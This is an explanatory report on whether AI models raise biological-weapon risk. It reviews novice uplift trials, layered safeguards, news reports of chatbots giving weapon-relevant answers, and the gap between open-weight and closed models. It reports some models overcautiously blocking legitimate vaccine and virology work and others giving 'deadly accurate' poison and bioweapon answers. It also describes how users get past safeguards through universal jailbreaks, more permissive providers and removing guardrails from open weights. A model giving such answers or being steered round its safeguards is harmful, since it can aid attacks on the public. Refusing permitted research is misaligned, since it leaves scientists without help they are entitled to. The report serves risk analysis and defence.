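The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no protocols and no help from staff. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard. Three core tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three tasks.

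| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full analysis. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. The group with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people with models than without reached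 the step.

### Why four and five completions settle so little

The completion rate was 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79. Taken literally, this means that the models made success slightly less likely, but different outcomes for four of the 153 people would have reversed the result. If two more people with models had finished, and two fewer without, the rates would have been 6 of 77 and 3 of 76, a ratio of almost 2.

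A short calculation shows how wide the uncertainty is. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of such a ratio, and its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is approximately

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65.

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. On the original scale, that means dividing and multiplying 0.79 by about 3.6, which gives 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a slightly different method and got 0.24 to 2.62. If the true completion rate without a model is 6.6%, the trial is compatible with a rate from 1.6% to 17% with one.

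Almost all of the 0.65 comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, where 4 and 5 are the numbers of people who finished. Recruiting more people helps only because it increases those numbers. With ten times as many participants and the same completion rates, 40 and 50 people would have finished, and the range would have narrowed to roughly 0.53 to 1.18.

The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, while a separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

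The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish with a model's help, since only 5% did. They may still have been right about the relative advantage, because their figures imply that models would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's range. The claim that the trial disproved large expectations of uplift is therefore correct about the number of successful novices but overstated if it refers to the relative advantage.

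Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the same range in round figures and reasonably concludes that there was probably no large effect. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, because AI helped with many of the smaller steps. But the combined estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison, since the team chose the method after seeing the results.

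### Why the models did not help more

Some of the participants' difficulties were physical. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos can show a technique rather than just describe it. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those without became more convinced that it would have helped.

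People also used the models unevenly. Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded a picture, though doing so might have helped them work out what had gone wrong. But those who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise a bad answer or think of the right follow-up question.

Bad answers were common. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. Before the practical work, participants had to make some choices that they could work out entirely at a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group made these choices correctly. Only 12 then succeeded, so poor laboratory skill looked like the main problem.

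The notebooks showed, however, that many of the 56 had ordered the right materials among several others and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people began their final attempt with a plan that could work. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of the 29, compared with 21% of all 56. The practical work was still hard, but the models' mistakes had stopped many people before their laboratory skills could make a difference.

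The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, because those who chose correctly were perhaps also more careful at the bench. Still, the reanalysis weakens the claim that the trial showed tacit knowledge to be an insurmountable barrier. It also makes the trial a less reliable guide to the present. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Based on transcripts, they expect that future trials could find more uplift, but confirming this would require a new trial with people in a laboratory.

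### The trial on computer-based tasks

Another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found a large gain from using AI models. Fifty-seven novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one longer task under one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

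Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy means odds of about 0.05 and 17% means about 0.20. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, which is still a very large gain.

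On SecureBio's virology test, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for experts using the internet. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. Having a model generally improved scores, except on a long virology task, where people with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. All the participants had received the key paper for that task, so the models had less to add. The researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes the result harder to interpret.

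The study had other weaknesses. The sample was small, the participants knew whether they had a model, and some had experience testing AI systems, which a typical novice lacks. But the effect was large and appeared on seven of the eight sets of tests, so these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

### How both results can be right

The computer trial found a large gain and the laboratory trial did not. Both used the leading models of mid-2025, so a difference between models cannot explain the different results. Chance alone is also an unlikely explanation, because the top of the laboratory trial's range only just reaches the bottom of the computer trial's range.

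The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. In a computer-based test, a novice can succeed by submitting the model's answer without understanding it. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so some participants evidently made the answers worse. In a laboratory, the novice has to turn the answer into a physical result, and the model cannot handle the equipment or detect contamination in a dish it has not been shown.

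Mistakes are also more serious in a laboratory. Even when Zhang's participants who used models said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. A confident wrong answer loses one mark on a test, but it can waste a week in an experiment that takes days, and every later stage depends on it. A model can therefore improve many separate answers without helping people complete many more experiments.

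The main laboratory outcome also depended on a few unusually capable people. Only participants who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt to produce the virus, and 12% of the internet group managed both. If success at DNA assembly had been unrelated to success at those tasks, about 2% would have completed all three core tasks (0.12 × 0.18). Instead, 6.6% did, so success was concentrated in the same few participants. The trial provides little evidence of how much models helped them, and a determined attacker may be more like them than like the average volunteer.

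These results are consistent if models from mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with knowledge but modestly or not at all with completing laboratory work. The laboratory result deserves more weight in judging the risk of an attack, because an attacker has to produce a working weapon. But it comes from models that are now more than a year old.

### Trained biologists and groups

The laboratory trial tested only novices working alone. In an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's organisers points out that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when they are trying to make something new. There appears to be no published trial of how much AI helps trained biologists with dangerous laboratory work.

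Studies of whether AI helps with planning have had mixed results. In OpenAI's 2024 study, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In 2025, Anthropic asked a biosecurity expert to spend two days testing whether Claude Opus 4 could help specialists develop new threats. The expert found that the model gave some help in at least one area, but judged that it was unlikely to help specialists "to a substantially concerning degree". Anthropic reported a stronger effect in 2026, in a trial of 33 biologists with doctorates. Those with AI models averaged 0.64 out of 1 for their written protocols, compared with 0.37 for those with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

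Biologists can recognise some of the bad advice that misled the novices, and they already have many of the practical skills that a model cannot provide, so they may be the first people AI could help to do something very dangerous. There are far fewer biologists than novices, and most have careers and colleagues that make an attack less attractive and harder to hide. The shortage of evidence about biologists is still a serious gap, because AI could help them even if studies found that it gave novices little help.

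### The obstacles that remain

An attacker with enough skill still needs materials, equipment, money and time, and must avoid discovery. None of the trials tested all of this. Active Site gave its participants a stocked laboratory, so their success rates probably overstate what a lone novice could do from scratch. But the participants had only eight weeks and could not study between sessions, while a patient attacker would have more time.

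Anthropic argues that material obstacles have become smaller because DNA synthesis is cheaper, and standard kits and laboratory equipment are easier to get. Even so, an obstacle can become smaller and still stop most people. How much this matters is easiest to see with a simple calculation:

expected attacks = people who try × share with enough skill × share who overcome everything else.

Suppose that 100 people try over some period, that 2% have the skill, and that 10% of those overcome everything else. The expected number of successful attacks is 100 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2. If AI makes the necessary skill five times as common, the number rises to 1. If only 1% overcome the other obstacles, the same uplift raises it from 0.02 to 0.1. The relative increase is fivefold in both cases, but the danger is ten times smaller where the other obstacles are stronger. (These numbers are invented, and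 the real ones are unknown.)

The calculation also assumes that people who gain skill from AI are as likely as anyone else to overcome the remaining obstacles. They may be less likely, since people without training usually lack a laboratory and professional contacts too. Forecasters seem to have expected risk to rise less than skill. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That would fit if a quarter of the original risk came from people affected by the uplift, because 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The rest could come from laboratory accidents and attackers who already have the skill.

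Exercises in which experts imagine an AI-enabled attack cannot measure whether AI makes one more likely, because the participants start by assuming that AI has enabled it. RAND and the organisation Helena brought 22 experts together for such an exercise in Washington in January 2026 and published the proceedings in May. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), they considered an engineered pandemic virus, an attack on crops with an engineered fungus, and an attack on critical infrastructure with bacteria. This kind of exercise can expose weak points in a government's response.

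### The case for existing measures

MIT Technology Review's Japanese article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI creates biological weapons", 2026) notes that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient. The published evidence reasonably supports that view. Few people want to carry out a biological attack, and even well-funded groups with trained members have failed. The largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI, and anyone who gains the skill must still obtain what they need undetected. On this view, controls on dangerous organisms, laboratories and suppliers matter more than what happens in a chatbot.

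Other specialists think the danger already exists. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models "are already capable of guiding motivated users" to develop biological weapons. But their examples concern guidance, and the laboratory trial shows that people can have guidance and still be far from a finished result. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts that Bettelheim and Owens describe, 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The question did not separate people who see a present danger from people who expect one, so we can't tell from the result how many hold each view.

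The International AI Safety Report 2026 does not settle this disagreement. Hong and colleagues cite it both for the importance of biological risk and for the point that too few studies had tested whether models with high benchmark scores help people in real laboratories. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) had raised a similar question about the tests behind Anthropic's safeguards. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far such tests are from estimating real-world danger.

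The sceptics' position is strongest for a lone novice using a model from mid-2025. AI probably gave such a person modest help at some stages, but there is no good evidence that it made a working weapon likely. The position is weaker for trained biologists, whom nobody has tested in the relevant way, and for newer models, which make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back. Altman's worry is therefore plausible, but the trials have not shown that AI has already made a biological attack much more likely.

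Better evidence would arrive slowly even with full funding. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The companies released four new leading models while it was running. The essay proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do. It also advises AI companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because classifiers take months to develop.

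## Blocking misuse at the model, and how well it has held

Altman predicted in January 2026 that restricting access and using classifiers would not work for much longer. By December these measures had not failed in the models that AI companies control, where safeguards still stop many of the requests they were designed to stop. But the safeguards have also let through some accurate answers about weapons, cover only part of the biology that could do harm, and hinder legitimate biologists. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore relying more on knowing who the user is.

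### The layers

Companies that want to block misuse combine several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. They first train the model to refuse dangerous requests or to answer them only in general terms. This training is never completely reliable, partly because people search for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field.

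Classifiers add a second barrier, since a person who tricks the model into answering still has to get the answer past them. The company can also improve the classifiers without retraining the model.

The company also monitors accounts, because fifty questions about a virus from one person over a month may look suspicious even if each looks innocent on its own. Automated systems flag suspicious accounts for staff to review, and the company can ban the user or inform the police. These steps often come after the user has already received an answer.

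Trusted access relaxes some of these restrictions for vetted users. It belongs with the other layers because it lets a company be stricter with everyone else. Refusing the public a detailed answer about a virus does less harm if a vaccine laboratory can still get one.

### OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes all of these layers in unusual detail. OpenAI wanted to prevent two kinds of misuse: novices making known biological threats, and experts making or modifying them. Biosecurity specialists helped it work out the stages of an attack and where an AI model could assist. They concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. *Risky Business*, an assessment by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, points out that this gives the company time to notice and intervene.

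OpenAI then sorted biological content into categories. Help with weaponization has no likely legitimate use, so OpenAI trained the model to refuse it outright. The model must never give detailed high-risk dual-use content, which is practical help with altering or growing organisms that can reproduce. It may provide general scientific explanations, which are low-risk.

OpenAI tested this training with prompts from PhD biologists trying to get forbidden help. ChatGPT Agent responded safely to 87.9% of the prompts, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, which OpenAI did not rate as High. On difficult requests that resembled real traffic, it responded safely 96.9% of the time.

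Two classifiers check everything that passes through the product. A fast one picks out conversations about biology. A reasoning model then decides which category an answer belongs to and whether the user may see it. OpenAI measures both by recall, the share of relevant material that a classifier catches, and precision, the share of what it catches that is relevant. The fast classifier had a recall of 96% and a precision of 74%. On a set of deliberately hard examples, the reasoning model had a recall of 84% and a precision of 65%, so it missed about one dangerous exchange in six and about a third of its alarms were false. OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms to miss less.

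The model failed on 12.1% of the biologists' prompts, and the two classifiers in sequence would miss about 20% of dangerous material (1 − 0.96 × 0.838). If the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the hardest requests would get through (0.121 × 0.196). But they probably don't fail independently, since a request disguised well enough to get past the model may get past a classifier too. OpenAI also used different test sets for each layer. This rough estimate is therefore more useful for showing why layers help than for predicting how often they fail.

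To test its account monitoring, OpenAI put two days of its testers' conversations through the normal review process. The system flagged every active tester, and staff banned them all. This was a fairly easy test because the testers' requests for dangerous help were concentrated.

OpenAI also tested whether novices could get useful help with the safeguards switched on, whereas the trials of Claude Opus 4 and the Active Site laboratory trial removed them. Contractors trained in other sciences took two quizzes about biological threats, one of them with ChatGPT Agent. Scores averaged 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it on one topic, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT Agent did not have a large effect. But each quiz lasted only an hour, and OpenAI expects a real attacker to persist for weeks.

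Outside testers still find weaknesses in the safeguards of leading models, though it takes more effort than it used to. OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It argued that finding one would be difficult, that it could ban people who tried, and that a programme rewarding researchers who report jailbreaks would help it fix them quickly. It also planned a less restricted version for vetted customers, which would answer detailed dual-use questions but still refuse help with weapons.

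### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic had introduced a similar system two months earlier with Claude Opus 4. It calls the system AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), after a set of requirements in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says the requirements aim to make models harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to prevent theft of a model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned, because a thief could run the model without any classifiers.

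Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy requires these protections even when it has not established that a model is far enough below a danger threshold. Anthropic's decision, like OpenAI's on ChatGPT Agent, was a precaution, so neither case shows how many attacks the safeguards prevented, if any.

The ASL-3 plan focuses on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic runs classifiers in real time to block dangerous exchanges, then uses more powerful ones offline to look for successful and attempted jailbreaks. It exempts some users from the real-time restrictions. OpenAI's reasoning model checks an answer before the user sees it. A check made afterward doesn't keep users waiting, but it can only limit the damage from an answer they have already seen.

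Anthropic's restrictions were also narrower than OpenAI's. Its early classifiers mostly targeted information that would help novices recreate known biological weapons, while OpenAI also restricted detailed help with much dual-use research. Narrower restrictions interfere less with ordinary science, but they leave more potentially harmful work outside the classifiers' scope, as Anthropic found in 2026.

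### Why a good filter stops so many innocent requests

Dangerous requests are very rare, so even an accurate filter will mostly stop harmless ones. Suppose that a company receives 1 billion ordinary requests and 1,000 dangerous ones each day. Its filter misses 1% of the dangerous requests and wrongly stops 0.1% of the ordinary ones. (These are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any real product.)

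| | Requests per day | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |

Only about one in a thousand stopped requests is dangerous. If each stopped request took two minutes to review, the company would need more than 4,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Suppose it instead tightened the filter to miss only 0.5% of dangerous requests, and this raised the share of ordinary requests stopped to 0.5%. The company would then prevent five more dangerous answers a day but block another four million harmless requests.

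The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's reasoning model, which had a precision of 65% on a test set with many dangerous examples. Such examples are much rarer in real traffic, so a far larger share of its alarms there would probably be false.

The ten missed requests could be trivial or very serious, depending on who sent them. Someone who needed ten answers and had a 1% chance of success each time would have to ask about 1,000 times, and account monitoring should easily catch a person with 990 blocked requests. But someone with a universal jailbreak might get the ten answers in ten attempts. The filter's miss rate could be 1% in both cases, which is why companies care more about universal jailbreaks than about the average miss rate.

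False alarms are also unevenly distributed. A virologist may set off a biological classifier several times a day, far more often than someone planning a holiday. If professional biologists sent 5 million of the billion requests and received 800,000 of the million false alarms, the filter would stop 16% of their requests, even though the overall false alarm rate would still be 0.1%.

The safeguards withhold some help from biologists by design. OpenAI's high-risk category explicitly includes research on vaccines and medicines, so a vaccine researcher may get a vague answer because the model is following the policy. Even the specialists OpenAI asked to attack ChatGPT Agent reported 25 cases where it was needlessly cautious. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it admitted that its classifiers would sometimes block harmless requests because it had deliberately made them strict.

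### What the companies do now

OpenAI has extended its biological safeguards to far more people. Since *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), it has treated ChatGPT's default models, including the free one, as High. This closes a gap from 2025, when a person refused by the reasoning version of GPT-5 could try another version.

OpenAI has also tried to reduce how much help users lose to refusals. With GPT-5, it introduced a form of training called safe completions, which teaches the model to give as much help as it safely can instead of either answering fully or refusing. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. If that holds for biology, better training can reduce both kinds of error, whereas adjusting a filter's threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

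Anthropic now restricts a wider range of biology requests than it used to. It was confident that its 2025 models could not give much help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous research, but it can no longer say this of its newest models. Dual-use requests to Fable 5, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, therefore go to the less capable Opus 5. Biologists still get an answer, and Anthropic plans to offer them Fable's full abilities in biology through trusted access.

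Anthropic also sells one model under two names. According to its *System Card* (2026) of September, Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards, and Anthropic does not offer Mythos models to the general public.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, including fraud and use from countries where the company doesn't offer its products, so they don't show how many people sought biological weapons. The rise could come from more abuse, better detection, or a few operators who each create thousands of accounts.

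### The Wall Street Journal's report on ChatGPT

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ordinary users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (summarized in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). ChatGPT had answered some of them in terms a high-school student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to the newspaper's sources.

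Pearl places the requests in the summer of 2025. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* describes them as continuing since then, so it is unclear what period the "hundreds" cover. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. According to The Decoder, employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, and OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating in the autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that models should not refuse too often, because refusals would obstruct health researchers. If that is accurate, concern about false alarms directly influenced how strict OpenAI was willing to be.

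OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. It said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt people seeking dangerous biological information. It banned the users but did not inform the authorities. The company says it contacts the police when it judges a threat credible and real. According to the trade site CybersecAsia, no US federal law requires AI companies to report such requests, so each company sets its own rule.

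The report is good evidence that blocking failed in some cases. Neither refusal training nor any classifier that was running prevented the accurate answers. Account monitoring identified the users, but too late to stop them from reading what ChatGPT had written. Part of the problem may have been that the safeguards did not cover every version of the model. OpenAI treated only the reasoning version as High in its *GPT-5* system card, and neither Pearl nor The Decoder says which version gave the answers.

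It is much weaker evidence about the danger from these users. Pearl thinks the newspaper strongly implies that they were real customers rather than testers, but a real customer may be curious, writing a novel or trying to provoke the chatbot. Nobody has reported that any of them made a weapon. Most of the requests were about poisons, so there may have been few accurate answers about disease-causing organisms.

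### The New York Times investigation

Three months earlier, the New York Times had published an investigation based on scientists' conversations with chatbots. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) describes the scientists as a small group of biosecurity experts who test products for AI companies. They showed the newspaper transcripts in which several widely available chatbots gave detailed help with turning pathogens into weapons.

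The best-known example comes from David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a syndicated article in The Star, reports that an AI company hired him to test a chatbot before its release in the summer of 2025, and that its answers horrified him. His experience shows that an unreleased model could produce alarming material, but it is weaker evidence about the safeguards the public later encountered, because the company had hired him to find such problems while it could still fix them.

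Alexe (2026) reports in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* that developers replied that the scientists had tested older models and that newer ones refuse more. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra are consistent with this. But some of the older models had been on public sale, so better blocking in newer models would not excuse the earlier failures.

The scientists had no harmful intent, so the investigation cannot show how often people with such intent use chatbots. It also gives no failure rate, because a few striking transcripts do not show how many similar requests the chatbots refused. The transcripts are also weak evidence of what a novice could achieve, since experts know what to ask. Experts quoted in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* considered a major biological attack unlikely, but thought AI could make one easier for people with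 scientific training or malicious intent.

### Anthropic's five research cases

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own evidence in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The five research cases mentioned earlier are particularly useful for judging how well blocking works, because Anthropic describes what its safeguards did in each one.

| Subject of the research | What the safeguards did | Help that Claude gave |
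|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Classifier blocked the funding application | Editing of later research documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Classifiers confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with planning and data |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Did not block the work | A complete funding application in about an hour |
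| Molecules from animal venoms | Largely did not interfere | A catalogue and a system for designing new molecules |
| Redesign of toxins | Largely did not interfere | Computer-based design and progress reports |

The classifiers worked best on research that made viruses more dangerous, which Anthropic had specifically designed them to stop. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with models that Anthropic considers incapable of expert work in biology. The researcher carried on, but the safeguards still achieved something by limiting the researcher to a much weaker assistant.

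Bans were less effective. The request about the mosquito-borne virus came through a service that let dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate use AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, shared its findings with other AI companies and governments, and helped shut down the networks involved, but the operator was back within days. The service also began using other companies' more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse.

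The poxvirus study and the work on venoms and toxins exposed a different weakness. The poxvirus researcher proposed to remove a gene and confirm that this weakened the virus, a normal way to study how a virus causes disease. The venom project aimed to develop painkillers and other medicines. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so it did not block this work. But the same knowledge could help someone make a virus or toxin more harmful. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm without a reliable way to identify the user's purpose.

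Under the newer safeguards, Fable 5 passes its dual-use requests to Opus 5, the model that drafted the poxvirus application. This keeps Fable's greater abilities away from unvetted biologists, but Opus 5 can already do substantial scientific work.

Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The researcher who was redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. That is suspicious, though scientists also keep secrets for commercial or bureaucratic reasons. When Anthropic examined a month of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

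Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* presents as fact what Anthropic described as a possibility, although the article also explains that vaccine research can look very much like work on a weapon. Because the details are secret, no outside virologist can examine the projects to check Anthropic's judgement and say whether they were alarming or routine. The cases include only people Anthropic detected, so they can't show how many it missed.

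None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos. They show that trained scientists with laboratories will hide their identities to use AI models, and that the models can save them time. Nobody has measured whether that help brought any of them closer to a weapon.

### From checking requests to checking users

Anthropic proposes trusted access, which it calls "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". It would keep filters for the most dangerous content and use information about accounts and institutions to decide who gets the rest. OpenAI also plans to offer trusted access, including to biodefence researchers.

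Vetting addresses the main weakness of classifiers, which is that they can't distinguish between identical requests sent for opposite reasons. It also lets companies help biologists whom a strict filter would frustrate. But it requires judgements that AI companies have little experience of making. The people in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, several of them with state support, so proof of a laboratory job would not have been enough to decide whether they should have access. A company would have to assess the institution and sometimes the government behind it. Even honest answers might not be enough, because according to Anthropic, the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive science.

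An insider such as the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would probably also pass the checks. OpenAI recognises that once it gives a laboratory a less restricted model, safety depends partly on that laboratory's security. The checks could also exclude legitimate researchers, because a small university laboratory in a poorer country may struggle to prove its legitimacy as easily as a large pharmaceutical company can.

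Altman's forecast looks partly right in this light. Classifiers still work, and they cover more users and more models than they did in January. But the idea that a company can recognise dangerous biology from the request alone has weakened, at least when the person asking is a trained scientist. Better vetting of users can help with that, but it doesn't stop someone from taking a refused request to a more permissive competitor or an open-weight model.

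## Models that no company controls

Altman explained his doubts about blocking more fully three months after the town hall. In Axios' *OpenAI’s warning*, an interview from April 2026, he said that AI companies could manage the biological risk for now. The leading models were in the hands of "pretty responsible companies", which could train them carefully and run good classifiers. But he thought the world was "not that far away" from "incredibly capable open source models that are very good at biology". Society would then have to withstand terrorist groups that used such models to try to create new pathogens. (Strictly, "open source" means that a developer also publishes its training code and data. Open-weight models are enough for his argument.)

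*Sam Altman warns of imminent “world-shaking” cyberattack risk* (Gülen, 2026) quotes Altman as calling this danger "no longer a theoretical thing". His next words, "or it's not going to be for much longer", make the statement a forecast. According to News From The States, he had warned at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 of a more distant prospect, foreign adversaries using superhuman AI to design a biological weapon.

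### What a download removes

OpenAI can use classifiers, account monitoring and bans because every ChatGPT request goes to its computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, where the developer never sees the requests. Classifiers run only if the user installs them, and there is no account to monitor or ban.

Refusal training comes with the model because it is part of the weights. But users can change the weights, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) warns that they can remove the guardrails. The developer also can't fix a weakness in copies that people already have. Google could fix one in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it keeps on its own servers. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the model's refusals of dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30%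 within three months after Google added a check to the service.

The largest open-weight models are still too big for home computers. They have trillions of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Most people therefore use these models through a hosting company, which could run its own classifiers, though a user can switch hosts or rent the hardware directly. But in August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year.

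Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram about its use of chatbots. *Five Things* reports that members kept accounts with several AI companies, so a refusal or suspension by one rarely mattered. The group was planning conventional attacks and was probably not pursuing biological weapons. Its experience, mostly from 2024, still suggests that the strictest company's safeguards offer little protection if a more permissive model is good enough.

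### How far behind open models are

The most capable open-weight models now come from China. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world for general ability, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that Moonshot gave away such an expensive model because it had too few computers to meet demand, and other companies could now run K3 on theirs.

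Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page now offers the weights for download. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each with 53. By 4 December, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

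Researchers usually express the gap as the number of months since closed models were equally good. Besides Epoch AI's estimates, there are others in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and in *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks.

| Estimate | Ability | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
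| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 (6–10 for most of 2025) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The longer gap on private benchmarks is probably more accurate. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, sometimes without meaning to, because the questions end up in its training data.

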